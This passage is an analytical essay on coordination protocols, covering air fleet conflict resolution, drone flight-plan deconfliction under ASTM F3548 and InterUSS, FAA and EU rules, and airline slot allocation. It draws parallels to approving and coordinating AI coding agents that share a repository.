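Aircraft could instead work out conflicts among themselves. *AUTOPILOT* (Thorndyke, McArthur and Cammarata, 1981) described four ways to divide planning among the aircraft in an area, which differed in how much the aircraft communicated and cooperated. *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981) gave speed, lower cost and reliability among the reasons to spread the work.

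A later study from the same research programme, *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, McArthur and colleagues, 1984), measured the burden in simulation. Each aircraft planned its own route through a space of 14 by 23 miles. Aircraft in a conflict first had to agree which of them would change its plan, since two that both swerved might still collide. The table gives averages over eight scenarios.

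| Which aircraft changes its plan | Messages per aircraft | Near misses and collisions per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The one picked by a fixed rule, using position, heading and speed | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| The one with the most freedom to manoeuvre | 28.6 | 1.4 |
| The one that knows most about the others' plans | 28.2 | 2.3 |

The fixed rule needed the least communication but broke down when three or four aircraft were in conflict at once. Choosing the aircraft with the most freedom cut errors by two-thirds but took more than twice as many messages. This method often picked an aircraft at the edge of the crowd, which had room to move. A fourth method had one aircraft work out the new plan and another fly it, but Steeb and colleagues tested it only briefly.

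Even the best of the three methods in the table averaged more than one near miss or collision per scenario, though every message arrived intact and all the aircraft cooperated. The experiments included no central controller, so they can't show that one would have done better. But they suggest that agents with different owners would need a lot of communication to replace a central controller, and would struggle most when many of them had conflicts at once.

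### Approving agents' actions one at a time

Approval suits actions that take effect at a definite moment, such as a merge or a payment, because a coordinator can hold them until it approves them. A specification called *ATC (Air Traffic Control)* applies this to coding agents. Each repository has one "tower", an agent that controls merging. An agent making a change gets a flight plan of milestones and reports evidence to the tower as it passes each one. It then runs a checklist, which by default covers tests, code style, documentation and whether the program builds, and asks for clearance to "land", or merge, the change. The tower checks the reports, puts the change in a queue, confirms that it is based on the latest version of the main code, and merges it. A change that fails the checklist goes back for repairs, and one that keeps failing returns to the design stage.

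Enforcement is easier for the tower than for an air traffic controller, who can't fly the aircraft and has to rely on the pilot to comply. The tower carries out the merge itself, so an agent without clearance cannot merge unless it has another way to write to the main code.

But the clearance comes late. An airliner gets one before take-off, whereas two coding agents could work for hours on incompatible changes and find out only when they asked to merge them. Approval before an agent starts work would be more useful than approval only at the end, just as advance planning worked better than late warnings in the scripted tests of coding agents. The agent also runs its own checklist, and the tower's steps do not include testing the combined code. A closer equivalent of Mallard would merge the change into a copy of the program, test the copy, and only then change the real program.

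The main cost of approval is waiting. Suppose one approver handles an average of 3 requests a minute, or one every 20 seconds. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, handling times vary randomly around their average, and the approver takes requests one at a time. The mean time in the system, from request to decision, is then

1 / (3 − arrivals per minute), in minutes.

| Requests per minute | Share of time the approver is busy | Mean time from request to decision |
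|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 2.5 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 minutes |

Increasing the load from 2.5 to 2.9 requests a minute adds 16% to the work but multiplies the delay by five. Random bursts of requests create a backlog, and an approver with almost no idle time clears it very slowly. At 3 requests a minute or more, the queue grows without limit.

A second approver helps a lot. If the two split 2.9 requests a minute evenly by area, each receives 1.45 and the mean time falls to 39 seconds. But the split creates a boundary, like the one between air traffic sectors. If a fifth of the requests affect both areas and need both approvers, each approver receives 1.74 a minute, and a single check takes 48 seconds on average.

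Requiring approval makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm from the delay. If one in 200 transfers of $50,000 to new suppliers contains an error that the approver would catch and nobody could reverse, each check saves $250 on average, and few invoices are so urgent that a ten-minute wait matters. A change to the code that charges customers is also a good candidate, because restoring the old code does not reverse the wrong charges. Saving a draft on an agent's own branch needs no approval, because an agent may do it dozens of times an hour, a mistake takes seconds to undo, and every request would delay the payments behind it in the queue.

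Some actions are too frequent for case-by-case approval, however important they are. The bank's trial interface in the payments example accepts 600 requests a minute, 200 times what this approver can handle. The approver could keep up with the same agents' 30 code changes an hour, with a mean time of 24 seconds from request to decision, if 20 seconds is enough to judge a code change. A person who spent ten minutes on each could approve only six an hour. Standard types of request would give the approver fewer things to check, as fixed lanes do for a controller.

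### Readback and handover for agents

When a pilot reads back a clearance, the controller can catch misheard numbers. Having an agent repeat its instructions is a weaker check, because a language model can copy a sentence perfectly and then do something else. Comparing the permission with the action itself works better. An approver could record the payee, amount, currency and expiry time, and the payment system could check the agent's actual request against that record. If the approver allowed 500 dollars and the agent requested 50,000 because its code counts in cents, the system would stop the payment. For a code merge, the record should identify the exact versions of the change and the main code that the approver saw, because an approval, like an air traffic clearance, accounts only for what was known when it was given.

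Agents also need a rule for what to do when the approver doesn't answer. Most can save their work and stop, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Agents therefore have less need for a pilot's emergency authority to depart from a clearance, though they should still be able to refuse one. But some tasks are dangerous to leave half-finished. An agent moving customer records between databases, for example, could leave both unusable if its permission ran out midway. Just as a controller ensures separation between aircraft, the approver should either clear the whole move along with a way to undo it, or divide it into steps that each leave the records in working order.

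An agent needs a handover to take over another's unfinished task. In *ATC (Air Traffic Control)*, an agent claims the right to edit by saying "my controls", the current holder answers "your controls", and an unalterable log records the exchange. Agents can also share control if they first agree on separate areas, such as different files.

Work also passes from one coordinator to another, for instance when a merged change goes from the shared repository to the system that releases software to one company's customers. Under the controllers' rules, the release system would have to accept the change before it arrived, and could set conditions first. The repository's coordinator would pass on any restriction still in force, such as "do not switch this on until the database has the new currency field". After acceptance, nobody could alter the change without the release system's approval. FAA controllers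 can do this in seconds because they work from the same rulebook, often with compatible screens. Two companies would first have to agree on how to write restrictions that both their systems could enforce.

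## Drone flight plans checked between competing service providers

When one approver handles every request, waiting times grow with traffic. Drone companies in the United States avoid this by having their service suppliers check flight plans against one another before take-off, without a controller approving each flight. This process is called *strategic deconfliction*. A shared index shows each supplier whose plans it needs to check, and the suppliers settle any conflicts by exchanging messages.

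The procedure comes from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known in the industry as F3548-21. ASTM is a private standards organisation, and operators follow this standard either by agreement or because a regulator requires it. Some suppliers file flight plans for many operators, and some delivery companies act as their own supplier.

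### What a filed plan contains

A drone's filed plan, or *operational intent*, consists of volumes of airspace with start and end times. A delivery plan is a chain of overlapping volumes along the route, while a roof inspection plan may be a single volume for the whole job. Two plans conflict if a volume in one shares even a single point in space with a volume in the other and their times overlap.

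The supplier makes the boxes large enough for the drone to stay inside them for a specified share of the flight. It allows for errors in the defined route, in the drone's estimate of its own position, and in how closely the drone follows the route. If these errors are independent, their typical sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 1, 3 and 4 metres give √(1 + 9 + 16), or about 5 metres. If the combined error follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, the drone is within 10 metres of its route about 95% of the time, so it would stay inside boxes 20 metres wide for about 95% of the flight. A drone with better navigation can use narrower boxes, which leaves more room for other drones.

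Suppliers exchange boxes of airspace instead of routes so that only a drone's own supplier has to know how well the drone flies. Otherwise each supplier would need an accurate model of every competitor's drones, and a supplier that couldn't keep its models accurate might space all those drones as widely as the worst one requires.

### How suppliers check one another's plans

Suppliers use the shared index, called the *discovery service*, to find out roughly where other plans are and whom to contact about them. InterUSS, an open-source project, maintains a version of the software. According to its *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the service neither stores nor processes flight details, which protects the privacy of operators and their customers. Each plan also has a *version token*, a code that changes whenever the plan changes. ASTM calls it an opaque version number.

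To file a plan, a supplier goes through these steps:

1. It drafts the boxes and asks the discovery service which other plans are nearby.
2. It contacts the suppliers that manage those plans. Each one sends back the exact boxes and the current version token.
3. It compares the boxes with its own and changes the route or the timing if they conflict.
4. It files the plan with the discovery service, along with the version token of every relevant plan.
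5. The service checks the tokens. If one is missing or out of date, the filing fails and the supplier has to fetch the latest details and try again.
6. If the tokens are complete, the service records the plan and issues a token for it. The supplier then sends the details to other suppliers that have asked for updates about the area.

The discovery service uses a coarse map to find nearby flight plans. It always finds plans that overlap, but it sometimes also returns plans that are only close, so a supplier may have to fetch details it doesn't need.

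InterUSS tests whether the token check works. One test files a plan, then tries to file an overlapping one without the first plan's token. The service passes if it refuses the second filing and lists the first plan in its reply.

The tokens prove that a supplier has obtained the latest version of the other plans, but not that its own plan avoids them. The service can't check this itself because it doesn't have the exact boxes. It also can't treat every overlap as an error, since some countries may let hobbyists' plans overlap if the pilots keep their drones apart by sight. ASTM therefore standardises how suppliers detect conflicts, but leaves each supplier to work out how to avoid them.

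### Two suppliers file at once

Suppose two suppliers, Alder and Birch, each plan a delivery flight 60 metres above the same car park. Alder's drone would be there from 12:10 to 12:12 and Birch's from 12:11 to 12:13. A third supplier has already filed a plan nearby, with the token C1.

| Time | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Finds the third supplier's plan and obtains C1 | Does the same |
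| 12:00:02 | Files with C1; the service accepts and issues token A1 | Is still working out a route |
| 12:00:03 | Waits for take-off | Files with C1; the service refuses because A1 is missing |
| 12:00:04 | Sends Birch its boxes and A1 | Sees the overlap from 12:11 to 12:12 and delays its flight by two minutes |
| 12:00:05 | Receives Birch's new plan | Files with C1 and A1; the service accepts and issues token B1 |

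Neither supplier saw the other's flight plan when it first checked, and neither did anything wrong. The token check caught the conflict because the service handles filings one after another, so the second to arrive always lacks the first one's token. Alder filed first, so it keeps its slot under ASTM's rule for flights of equal priority where the regulator forbids overlaps.

If Alder's delivery runs late, Alder has to file a change with the tokens C1 and B1 and plan around Birch. Alder's own token also changes, so any supplier still holding A1 has to fetch the new version before filing nearby.

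But if a programming error made Birch file its original route again at 12:00:05, this time with both tokens, the service would accept it. Alder would receive the plan and could notice the overlap, but both plans would already be on file. Safety therefore depends on each supplier's software comparing the boxes correctly, and the tokens cannot guarantee that it does.

### When a drone leaves its plan

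A plan is always in one of four states until the flight ends, when the supplier deletes it.

| State | Meaning | Tokens required to file? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has coordinated the plan, but the operator has not started to use it | Yes |
| Activated | The operator has started to use the plan | Yes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its plan in space or time, but may recover | No |
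| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | No |

If wind blows a drone out of its box, the supplier marks the plan as nonconforming and adds boxes that show where the drone might go. These can overlap other plans, and the supplier doesn't need tokens to file them, because collecting tokens would delay a warning about something already happening. Nearby suppliers receive the new boxes and can ask for the drone's position. Their operators decide whether to reroute or land, and anyone filing a new plan has to avoid the added boxes.

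If the drone gets back inside its original boxes, or its supplier agrees new ones with the other suppliers, the plan becomes activated again. If the drone stays out too long, or the operator loses control of it, the plan becomes contingent and can't return to normal. The supplier then replaces all the original boxes with new ones, which might cover a known route to an emergency landing site or, if nobody controls the drone, everywhere it could still reach.

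The exemption from tokens could tempt an operator to file tight boxes and then stray outside them. ASTM therefore also requires a check on how well each operator's flights keep to their plans over time. If its flights often stray, the operator may be drawing its boxes too small or misjudging how well its drones fly.

### Two coding agents file at once

The three companies that share a payments library could use this procedure, with a server at each company acting as the supplier for that company's ten agents. An agent's plan would state which functions it intends to change, how their behaviour will change, and when it expects to finish.

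Suppose the two conflicting changes from the earlier example, one switching a function from dollars to cents and the other adding an invoice page that calls it, are planned at the same moment by agents at different companies. Both agents check the index and find nothing. The first company files its plan and receives a token. The second company's filing fails because it lacks that token, so its server fetches the first plan and its agent learns about the change to cents. The agent can then write the page for cents and wait for the first change to merge.

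This works only if the index treats the invoice page as near the price function. Drones can collide only if they are close together, so a coarse map catches every conflict. For code, the index would have to record the functions each plan calls as well as those it changes. Software can trace most of these links automatically, but it may miss some, such as those between programs that communicate only through a database.

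Agents' plans are also harder to compare than drones' flight plans. All suppliers will get the same answer when they compute whether two boxes overlap, but deciding whether two changes to a program are compatible often takes judgement, and two companies' agents might disagree. The token would show only that the second company's server had fetched the plan, and its agent could still write the page for dollars. The companies would also need to test the combined code.

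Drones also have the advantage that a delivery company knows the route before take-off. An agent often finds out which functions it must change only after an hour of reading code and running tests. It could do that work without a plan, since reading doesn't interfere with other agents, and then file a plan before its first edit.

If an agent needs to change something outside its plan, it can stop and file again. A drone in a gust of wind can't do that, so agents have much less need for the exemption from tokens. The repository can also refuse to merge any change that goes beyond the filed plan, whereas the discovery service can't keep a drone inside its box. The exemption should remain for harm that has already begun, such as when an agent finds it has sent wrong charges to customers and should warn the other companies at once.

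Confidentiality remains a problem even if the index reveals little. Under ASTM's rules, a supplier can subscribe to an area and receive the details of every plan there, even if it has no flights of its own in the area. A company could follow all of a competitor's work in the same way unless the agreement between them forbade it.

### Results from Dallas

Drone operators first tested this system in regular commercial use in the suburbs of Dallas. The FAA had asked operators to propose a way to reduce the risk of collisions between drones, according to CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control organisations. Several operators flew or expected to fly around Dallas, so they set up a joint scheme there, with technical and operational committees and no reliance on government data services. In July 2024, the FAA (2024) authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace.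 Wing and its competitor Flytrex began daily flights in overlapping areas in May 2025, which Wing (2025) described as a first for the United States.

The scheme needed more than software. New suppliers sign an agreement on data sharing and governance, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. The Virginia Tech group that coordinated the early stages found in a study, summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, that the scheme also needed written entry criteria and simulation tests before live flights. Companies that wanted to coordinate their AI agents would probably need the same measures, because a participant that ignores the plans it fetches can harm all the others.

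*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) covers January and February 2026. By Flytrex's account, the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around the towns of Little Elm and Wylie, with no conflicts. They flew simultaneously on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day. In Wylie, a Wing base was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Daily flights roughly tripled from January to February, and by June there were nearly 10,000 flights a month in the overlapping airspace, according to a company announcement in sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026).

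These results show that competitors can run the procedure every day without staff at one company calling the other. They are weaker evidence about safety. Flytrex supplied the numbers, and the absence of conflicts means that the filed plans didn't overlap, which the software is designed to ensure. McNabb doesn't report how many plans the suppliers had to change, so it is hard to tell how many conflicts there would have been otherwise. Even if the figure meant that there were no collisions, 8,000 flights without one would be statistically compatible with a true collision rate as high as about one in 2,700 flights.

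The traffic was also light. The 8,000 flights, spread over 31 days, two towns and ten hours a day, come to about 13 an hour in each town. If each lasted ten minutes, about two drones would be over a town at once. A supplier can nearly always find a free route in such conditions. Researchers have to rely on simulations, such as those in CNA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report*, to learn what happens in crowded airspace.

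The results also do not cover aircraft outside the scheme. ASTM's standard deals only with conflicts between participating drones, except when an authorised body blocks off airspace for a crewed flight. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, but the benefit depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their flight plans.

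Flight plans can be checked against each other only if both drones take part. If 90% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both are participants in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of encounters. Even a perfect system would not prevent collisions in the other 19%, so it could reduce collisions only about fivefold. A hundredfold reduction would require at least 99.5% of drones to take part. The same arithmetic applies to agents that edit a shared repository, except that the repository's owners can refuse edits from agents that have filed no plan.

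### Certified suppliers in the United States and Europe

Suppliers in the Dallas scheme operate with letters of acceptance from the FAA. On 7 August 2025, the agency proposed general rules to replace such case-by-case arrangements. Part 108 would cover operators that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Under Part 146, the FAA would certify service suppliers, which it calls automated data service providers. Operators under Part 108 would have to remove conflicts between their flight plans before flight, either through a certified supplier or by becoming one themselves.

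Neither part is in force yet. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule, so it is due on 7 December 2026. It had not appeared by 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House office that examines regulations had been reviewing it since 10 July. In January, the FAA reopened public comment on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and give way to each other. Congress's audit office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between them.

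Certification would fill some of the gap that the tokens leave. The FAA could test whether a supplier's software compares plans correctly before letting the supplier join, and withdraw the certificate if the software later failed. Participation would also become mandatory for flights under Part 108, but not for drones that pilots fly within sight under the existing rules.

The European Union already has such a regime, called U-space, whose main regulation has applied since January 2023. Each government designates the areas where it applies. Drone operators there must generally use a certified service provider, which authorises each flight after checking it against official restrictions and the flight plans held by other providers. Providers must also identify drones in flight, tell operators where drones may not fly, and warn them of nearby traffic. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers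 can close part of a U-space area at short notice to let a crewed aircraft through.

The proposed US rules apply to a type of flight wherever it takes place, while U-space rules apply to flights within particular areas of airspace. U-space also gives governments a larger role in supplying data. Suppliers rely on a *common information service*, an official source of data about the airspace and its restrictions, which a government may entrust to a single provider. The technical details are still developing, and Teutsch, Schmitt and colleagues describe a European research project, ENSURE, that aims to standardise the interface to this service. The procedure for comparing plans can be the same on both continents, and ASTM uses "U-space service provider" as another name for a supplier.

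The European approach suits a code repository better, because the owners can require every agent to file a plan before it makes changes, whoever runs it and whatever model it uses. The US approach would require someone to define a class of agents and supervise them wherever they worked. That might make sense for agents that use many resources with no common owner, but it would take a regulator or a very broad agreement.

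### Scaling the discovery service

InterUSS recommends that each organisation hosting the discovery service run its own copy, with every copy's database able to reach all the others. InterUSS's *Kubernetes deployment* describes an arrangement in which three organisations run two database machines each. The service keeps running if one organisation goes offline, but it loses part of the record if two go offline at the same time.

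InterUSS also estimates what a country like the United States might need. It assumes 100 flights a month from each of about 350,000 professional pilots and about seven from each of two million hobbyists. That comes to 18.6 flights a second, or about 1.6 million a day. CANSO counted around 5,000 a day in the US scheme. With 1.5 seconds of database work per flight and peaks at 3.5 times the average, the service would have to handle about 98 requests at once. Each of the three organisations would need only about 13 processors, and the flight records would take up about 83 gigabytes.

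The estimate assumes that each request takes a tenth of a second, which may be optimistic under load. In *DSS NRID Performance Issues*, a user of the software, wing-utm-sharing-airspace, reported tests in 2025 in which some requests took more than ten seconds. Many requests were competing for the same records, and the database kept restarting conflicting operations. The slow requests mostly concerned the identification of drones in flight, and the user's tests of flight planning on the same system rarely timed out. But filings for a busy area also compete for the same records, so more hardware alone may not fix the problem.

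Filings are more likely to fail in busy areas, even if the database is fast. A filing fails if any relevant plan changes after the supplier fetches it and before the supplier files. If changes happen at random, at an average rate of r per second, and the supplier takes t seconds between fetching and filing, the chance of success on each attempt is e^(−rt).

| Changes to nearby plans | Time between fetching and filing | Chance of success | Average number of attempts |
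|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 2 seconds | 97% | 1.03 |
| One a second | 2 seconds | 14% | 7.4 |
| One a minute | 60 seconds | 37% | 2.7 |

A filing fails only because another plan has changed, so the system as a whole still makes progress. But a slow supplier may fail repeatedly while faster ones succeed. AI agents are likely to be slow. Software can compare boxes in a fraction of a second, whereas an agent might spend a minute reading another agent's plan and revising its own, as in the last row of the table.

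Agents may also file plans more often than drones do. If 1,000 agents, possibly all working in one repository, each filed one plan a minute, they would file about 17 a second, close to InterUSS's estimate for the whole United States. Plans that cover a whole task would reduce the number of filings but would keep other agents away from the code for longer.

One way to reduce the load is to divide the country into regions, each with its own discovery service. A flight that crosses a boundary must then appear correctly in both regions' records. Rios compares this to two prisoners in separate cells who play chess by calling out their moves, each with their own board. This can work, but the boards may end up showing different positions.

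InterUSS is looking for other solutions. Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability* reports on load tests and on an experimental version of the DSS based on Raft, a method for keeping records identical across several computers. The computers elect a leader that puts new entries in order, and an entry counts once a majority have stored it. This could be faster and simpler to run than a general-purpose distributed database. It would not stop tokens from going out of date, because the delay between fetching them and filing a flight plan arises mostly at the service providers.

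### Planning before flight or adjusting during it

Drone companies disagree about how much they can rely on advance plans. According to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*, Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson differ over the roles of strategic deconfliction, which is done before flight, and dynamic deconfliction, which adjusts routes as conditions change.

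Planning prevents many conflicts before any drone is in danger. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, reports simulations with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*. In one scenario, drones flew out and back from evenly spread bases. In the other, the traffic combined parcel deliveries from central hubs with medical flights and inspections of roads and railways. Strategic deconfliction improved safety in both scenarios, with drones keeping to their filed plans about 95% of the time.

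However, checking flight plans can't prevent a conflict with an aircraft that nobody knew about before take-off. Avi-Go's *Strategic Deconfliction Is Not Tactical Mitigation* summarises an analysis by Manuel Ignacio Pérez Pan, who warns that even an authorised and coordinated drone may meet aircraft that never appear on its crew's screen. Such encounters require detection and avoidance in flight, which ASTM's standard does not cover.

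Flight plans also use up a lot of airspace. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a box 200 metres long in 10 seconds. If it might arrive up to a minute early or late, the supplier has to reserve the box for 130 seconds, 13 times as long as the drone needs it. This matters little when few drones are flying, but in dense traffic the airspace would be fully reserved while most of it was still empty. Drones that could adjust their speed or route in flight could use shorter reservations.

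Companies that sell in-flight coordination make a similar argument. The Danish firm Skypuzzler is developing a "digital air traffic controller" and says drones will need one as traffic grows beyond today's low density, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic of reservations supports it. *As Drone Traffic Grows, Skypuzzler Makes the Case Against AI* (Magill, 2026) reports that the system also includes deconfliction before departure and uses mathematical algorithms instead of AI models.

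The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much coordination happens in planning and how much in flight. Commercial UAV News describes the FAA's model as having layers for both, and predicts relatively few requests to change course. A supplier can also revise an activated plan in flight if there is time to fetch the other plans and file again. When too few seconds remain for that exchange, the drones have to avoid each other directly.

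Coding agents depend less on perfect plans, because when two clash, one can stop while the other finishes. This causes some delay and may mean discarding some work. But two agents paying the same supplier's invoice cannot adjust once the second payment has gone out, so they need to detect the conflict before then.

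## Queues, schedules and priorities when capacity runs short

Comparing plans shows which ones conflict, but someone still has to wait when there are more users than places. Drone suppliers usually let whoever files first keep the slot. Airlines face the same problem whenever bad weather slows landings at a busy airport. In the 1990s, the airlines and the FAA redesigned the queue because the old one gave airlines reasons to withhold information.

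### How a ground delay programme works

When the FAA expects fog or storms to slow landings at an airport, it starts a *ground delay programme*, typically hours in advance. It sets a landing rate for each hour and gives each incoming flight a landing slot. Each aircraft waits at its departure airport until its slot time minus its flight time, so a 90-minute flight with a 12:20 slot leaves at 10:50. Before 1981, as Schummer and Vohra explain in *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (2013), aircraft took off anyway and circled near their destination until they could land, or diverted if they ran low on fuel. Waiting on the ground saves fuel and reduces crowding in the air around the airport.

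Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, counted ground delay programmes at San Francisco on 96 days in the first nine months of 1998, more than one day in three. The airport could then land about 30 aircraft an hour, but an average of 47 were scheduled in the busiest hour. It could catch up late in the evening, when few flights were due.

The FAA assigns the slots by *ration-by-schedule*, which gives the earliest slot to the flight that was first in the original timetable, the next slot to the second flight, and so on. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman (2003) stress in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* that nothing an airline reports on the day affects this order. They also show that the result is fair in the sense that nobody can shorten a flight's delay of *t* minutes without giving some other flight a delay of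 *t* minutes or more.

Suppose an airport normally lands an aircraft every two minutes, but fog increases the interval to four minutes. Three airlines, A, B and C, have six flights due between 12:00 and 12:10. After the FAA has rationed the slots, airline A cancels its second flight.

| Flight | Timetable | Slot after rationing | Slot after A2's cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
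| A2 | 12:02 | 12:04 | None |
| B1 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:04 |
| C1 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:08 |
| B2 | 12:08 | 12:16 | 12:16 |
| A3 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 12:12 |

The last column comes from a second method, *compression*, which fills the gaps that cancelled flights leave. Airline A owns the empty slot at 12:04, so its flights have first claim on it. A3 can't arrive before 12:10, so the slot goes to the next flight that can use it, B1. In exchange, airline A receives B1's old slot at 12:08. That is still too early for A3, so C1 takes it and airline A receives C1's old slot at 12:12, which A3 can use. A3's old slot at 12:20 is then free for any later flight.

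Compression cuts the total delay for the five remaining flights from 28 minutes to 12. Moving every flight up one place would have produced the same total, but A3 would have landed at 12:16. Under compression, A3 lands at 12:12, ahead of B2, because A3's airline gave up the slot. B2's delay stays the same.

### Why airlines used to withhold information

The FAA's earlier method, Grover-Jack, ranked flights by their latest estimated arrival times. Suppose B1 needs a small repair and can't arrive until 12:07. If airline B reports this under the old method, C1 moves ahead of B1, and B1 lands at 12:12. If the airline doesn't report it, B1 keeps its 12:08 slot and arrives in time to use it. Airlines called this the "double penalty", since a flight that was already late was delayed further because its airline reported the delay. Under ration-by-schedule, B1 gets 12:08 whether or not the airline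 reports the delay.

Cancellations posed a similar problem. An airline could move another of its own flights into the empty slot, but if none could use it, releasing the slot helped only competitors. Compression rewarded airlines for releasing slots. In the example, airline A's next flight lands eight minutes earlier than it would have if the airline had not reported the cancellation.

After the reform, the FAA learned of cancellations much sooner. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) compared the messages that airlines sent under the new system with what the old system would have recorded for the same flights. On average, notice came 48 minutes before scheduled departure under the new system and would have come 29 minutes after it under the old one. The incentive can't explain all of the improvement, because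 the reform also let airlines report cancellations by direct electronic message. Previously, they could do so only by telephone or by substituting another flight.

Between January 1998 and July 1999, compression reduced planned delays by 12.7% on average. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have achieved about half of this by rearranging their own flights, as the older rules already allowed. That leaves a little over 6% for trades between airlines. Jensen's figures for four airports are similar. Airlines' own substitutions saved 9.3% of the delay, and compression saved a further 5.6%.

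Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline can't gain under compression by lying about when its flights could arrive, but it can sometimes gain by holding on to a slot it can't use. In one of their examples, an airline has two empty slots and one remaining flight. If it releases both slots, the flight gets the fifth slot, but if it fills one with a dummy flight, the real flight gets the fourth. US transport officials were already worrying about dummy flights in 1996. The main deterrent is outside the algorithm. According to Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last*, an airline that used dummy flights would be exposed and probably punished, so the brief gain would not be worthwhile.

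No method of reassigning landing slots can prevent all manipulation without losing some efficiency. Schummer and Abizada (2017) prove in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* that airlines can manipulate any fully efficient method by misreporting arrival times, cancellations or the cost of delay to each flight. This partly justifies the FAA's practice of not asking airlines which flights are most urgent.

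### Priorities and lotteries for drones

Drone programmes ask operators to state their priority. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by a non-profit research organisation, tested what happens when operators declare their own. If two plans conflicted, the software kept the one with higher priority and delayed the other. It could not send a drone higher or by another route, so the simulated airspace filled up sooner than real airspace would.

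| Priority | Type of flight | Example | Flights in the densest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Base | Package delivery | 232 |
| 1 | Inspection | Checking power lines | 5 |
| 2 | Mission | Monitoring an oil spill | 5 |
| 3 | Emergency | Search and rescue | 8 |

In July 2025, pilots at a test range near Fairbanks, Alaska, repeated the same one-day schedule of 20 flights under different rules. Fifteen of the flights were planned for real drones, and five were simulated. Separately, CNA simulated days with 50, 100 and 250 flights, running each combination of rules and traffic level 50 times.

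At 250 flights a day, introducing priorities raised the proportion of cancelled flights by 16% and reduced the proportion that the software had to replan by 20%, according to the results chapter. The report's summary gives 15% and 22%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. High-priority flights had 91% fewer cancellations and 12% fewer changes of plan. Cancellations rose overall because most flights had the lowest priority, and one urgent flight could displace several of them. A delivery that the software delayed could conflict with another, which then had to move as well.

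CNA also compared two ways to choose between flights of equal priority. Under *first filed, first served*, the plan filed earlier stands. Under a lottery, the software collects the plans for each hour and puts them in random order five minutes before the hour begins. Flights that don't fit move to the next hour, as do flights filed during the hour of their planned departure.

The lottery reduced cancellations by 84% but increased changes of plan by 86%. CNA states in a later chapter that the lottery reduced both, but this contradicts these figures and its own concluding table. The field trials weakly support an increase, with 26 replanned flights in two lottery runs and 22 in the two matching runs without one. The lottery therefore seems to turn many cancellations into delays. For a parcel, a delay is usually better than a cancellation, and the pilots preferred the lottery because changes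 arrived at predictable times.

The lottery's good results may not be due to randomness. The lottery also froze the schedule for an hour at a time, which protected deliveries from late requests with higher priority. A first-filed rule with the same freeze might do as well, but CNA didn't test one.

The freeze also works poorly for emergencies. In the simulations, every emergency flight was filed 15 minutes before its intended departure, at a random time of day. About three-quarters of these flights would therefore be filed and due to leave within the same hour, and would have to wait an average of 22 minutes for the next hour to begin. CNA suggests studying a hybrid that schedules emergency flights immediately and uses the lottery for everything else.

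On the last day in Alaska, the pilots could decide when to file and fly, and they all tried to go as early as possible. The commercial pilot, whose deliveries had the lowest priority, had to replan constantly and eventually combined several deliveries into one flight, which went outside the airspace in the filed plans. CNA mentions that during the trials somebody changed a flight's priority to "emergency" to fly immediately because time was short. These are only anecdotes from a handful of pilots, but the pilots had little at stake, and commercial operators would have more reason to exaggerate the priority of their flights.

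The shared-airspace programme that began around Dallas is more cautious about self-declared priority. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, describes a version of the programme's rules that suppliers had to support by 6 March 2026. That version has only two priority levels, low and high, and an operator that wants to use the high level must submit a justification to a programme committee.

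A high-priority plan may overlap low-priority plans, including those of drones already in the air. A low-priority flight can't start until its supplier has checked that it doesn't conflict with a high-priority one. If the drone is already flying, its operator receives a warning and the pilot decides what to do. Participants had asked for a way to track how much high-priority flights disrupt others, but the monthly reports didn't yet include one. Without that information, the committee will find it hard to tell whether it is approving too many high-priority flights.

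The committee's task is easier because many urgent flights belong to recognisable categories, and an outsider can check, for example, whether an operator runs an air ambulance. The FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion* lists emergencies, military and national security operations, public services such as air ambulances and police, and FAA-designated missions such as search and rescue.

### Thirty changes for six test slots

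The 30 agents at the three companies that share a payments library finish 30 changes an hour, but the companies' test server can complete only six sets of tests an hour. Schummer and Vohra note that their results also apply to jobs queuing for a server if owners may swap jobs within their own part of the queue or with one another.

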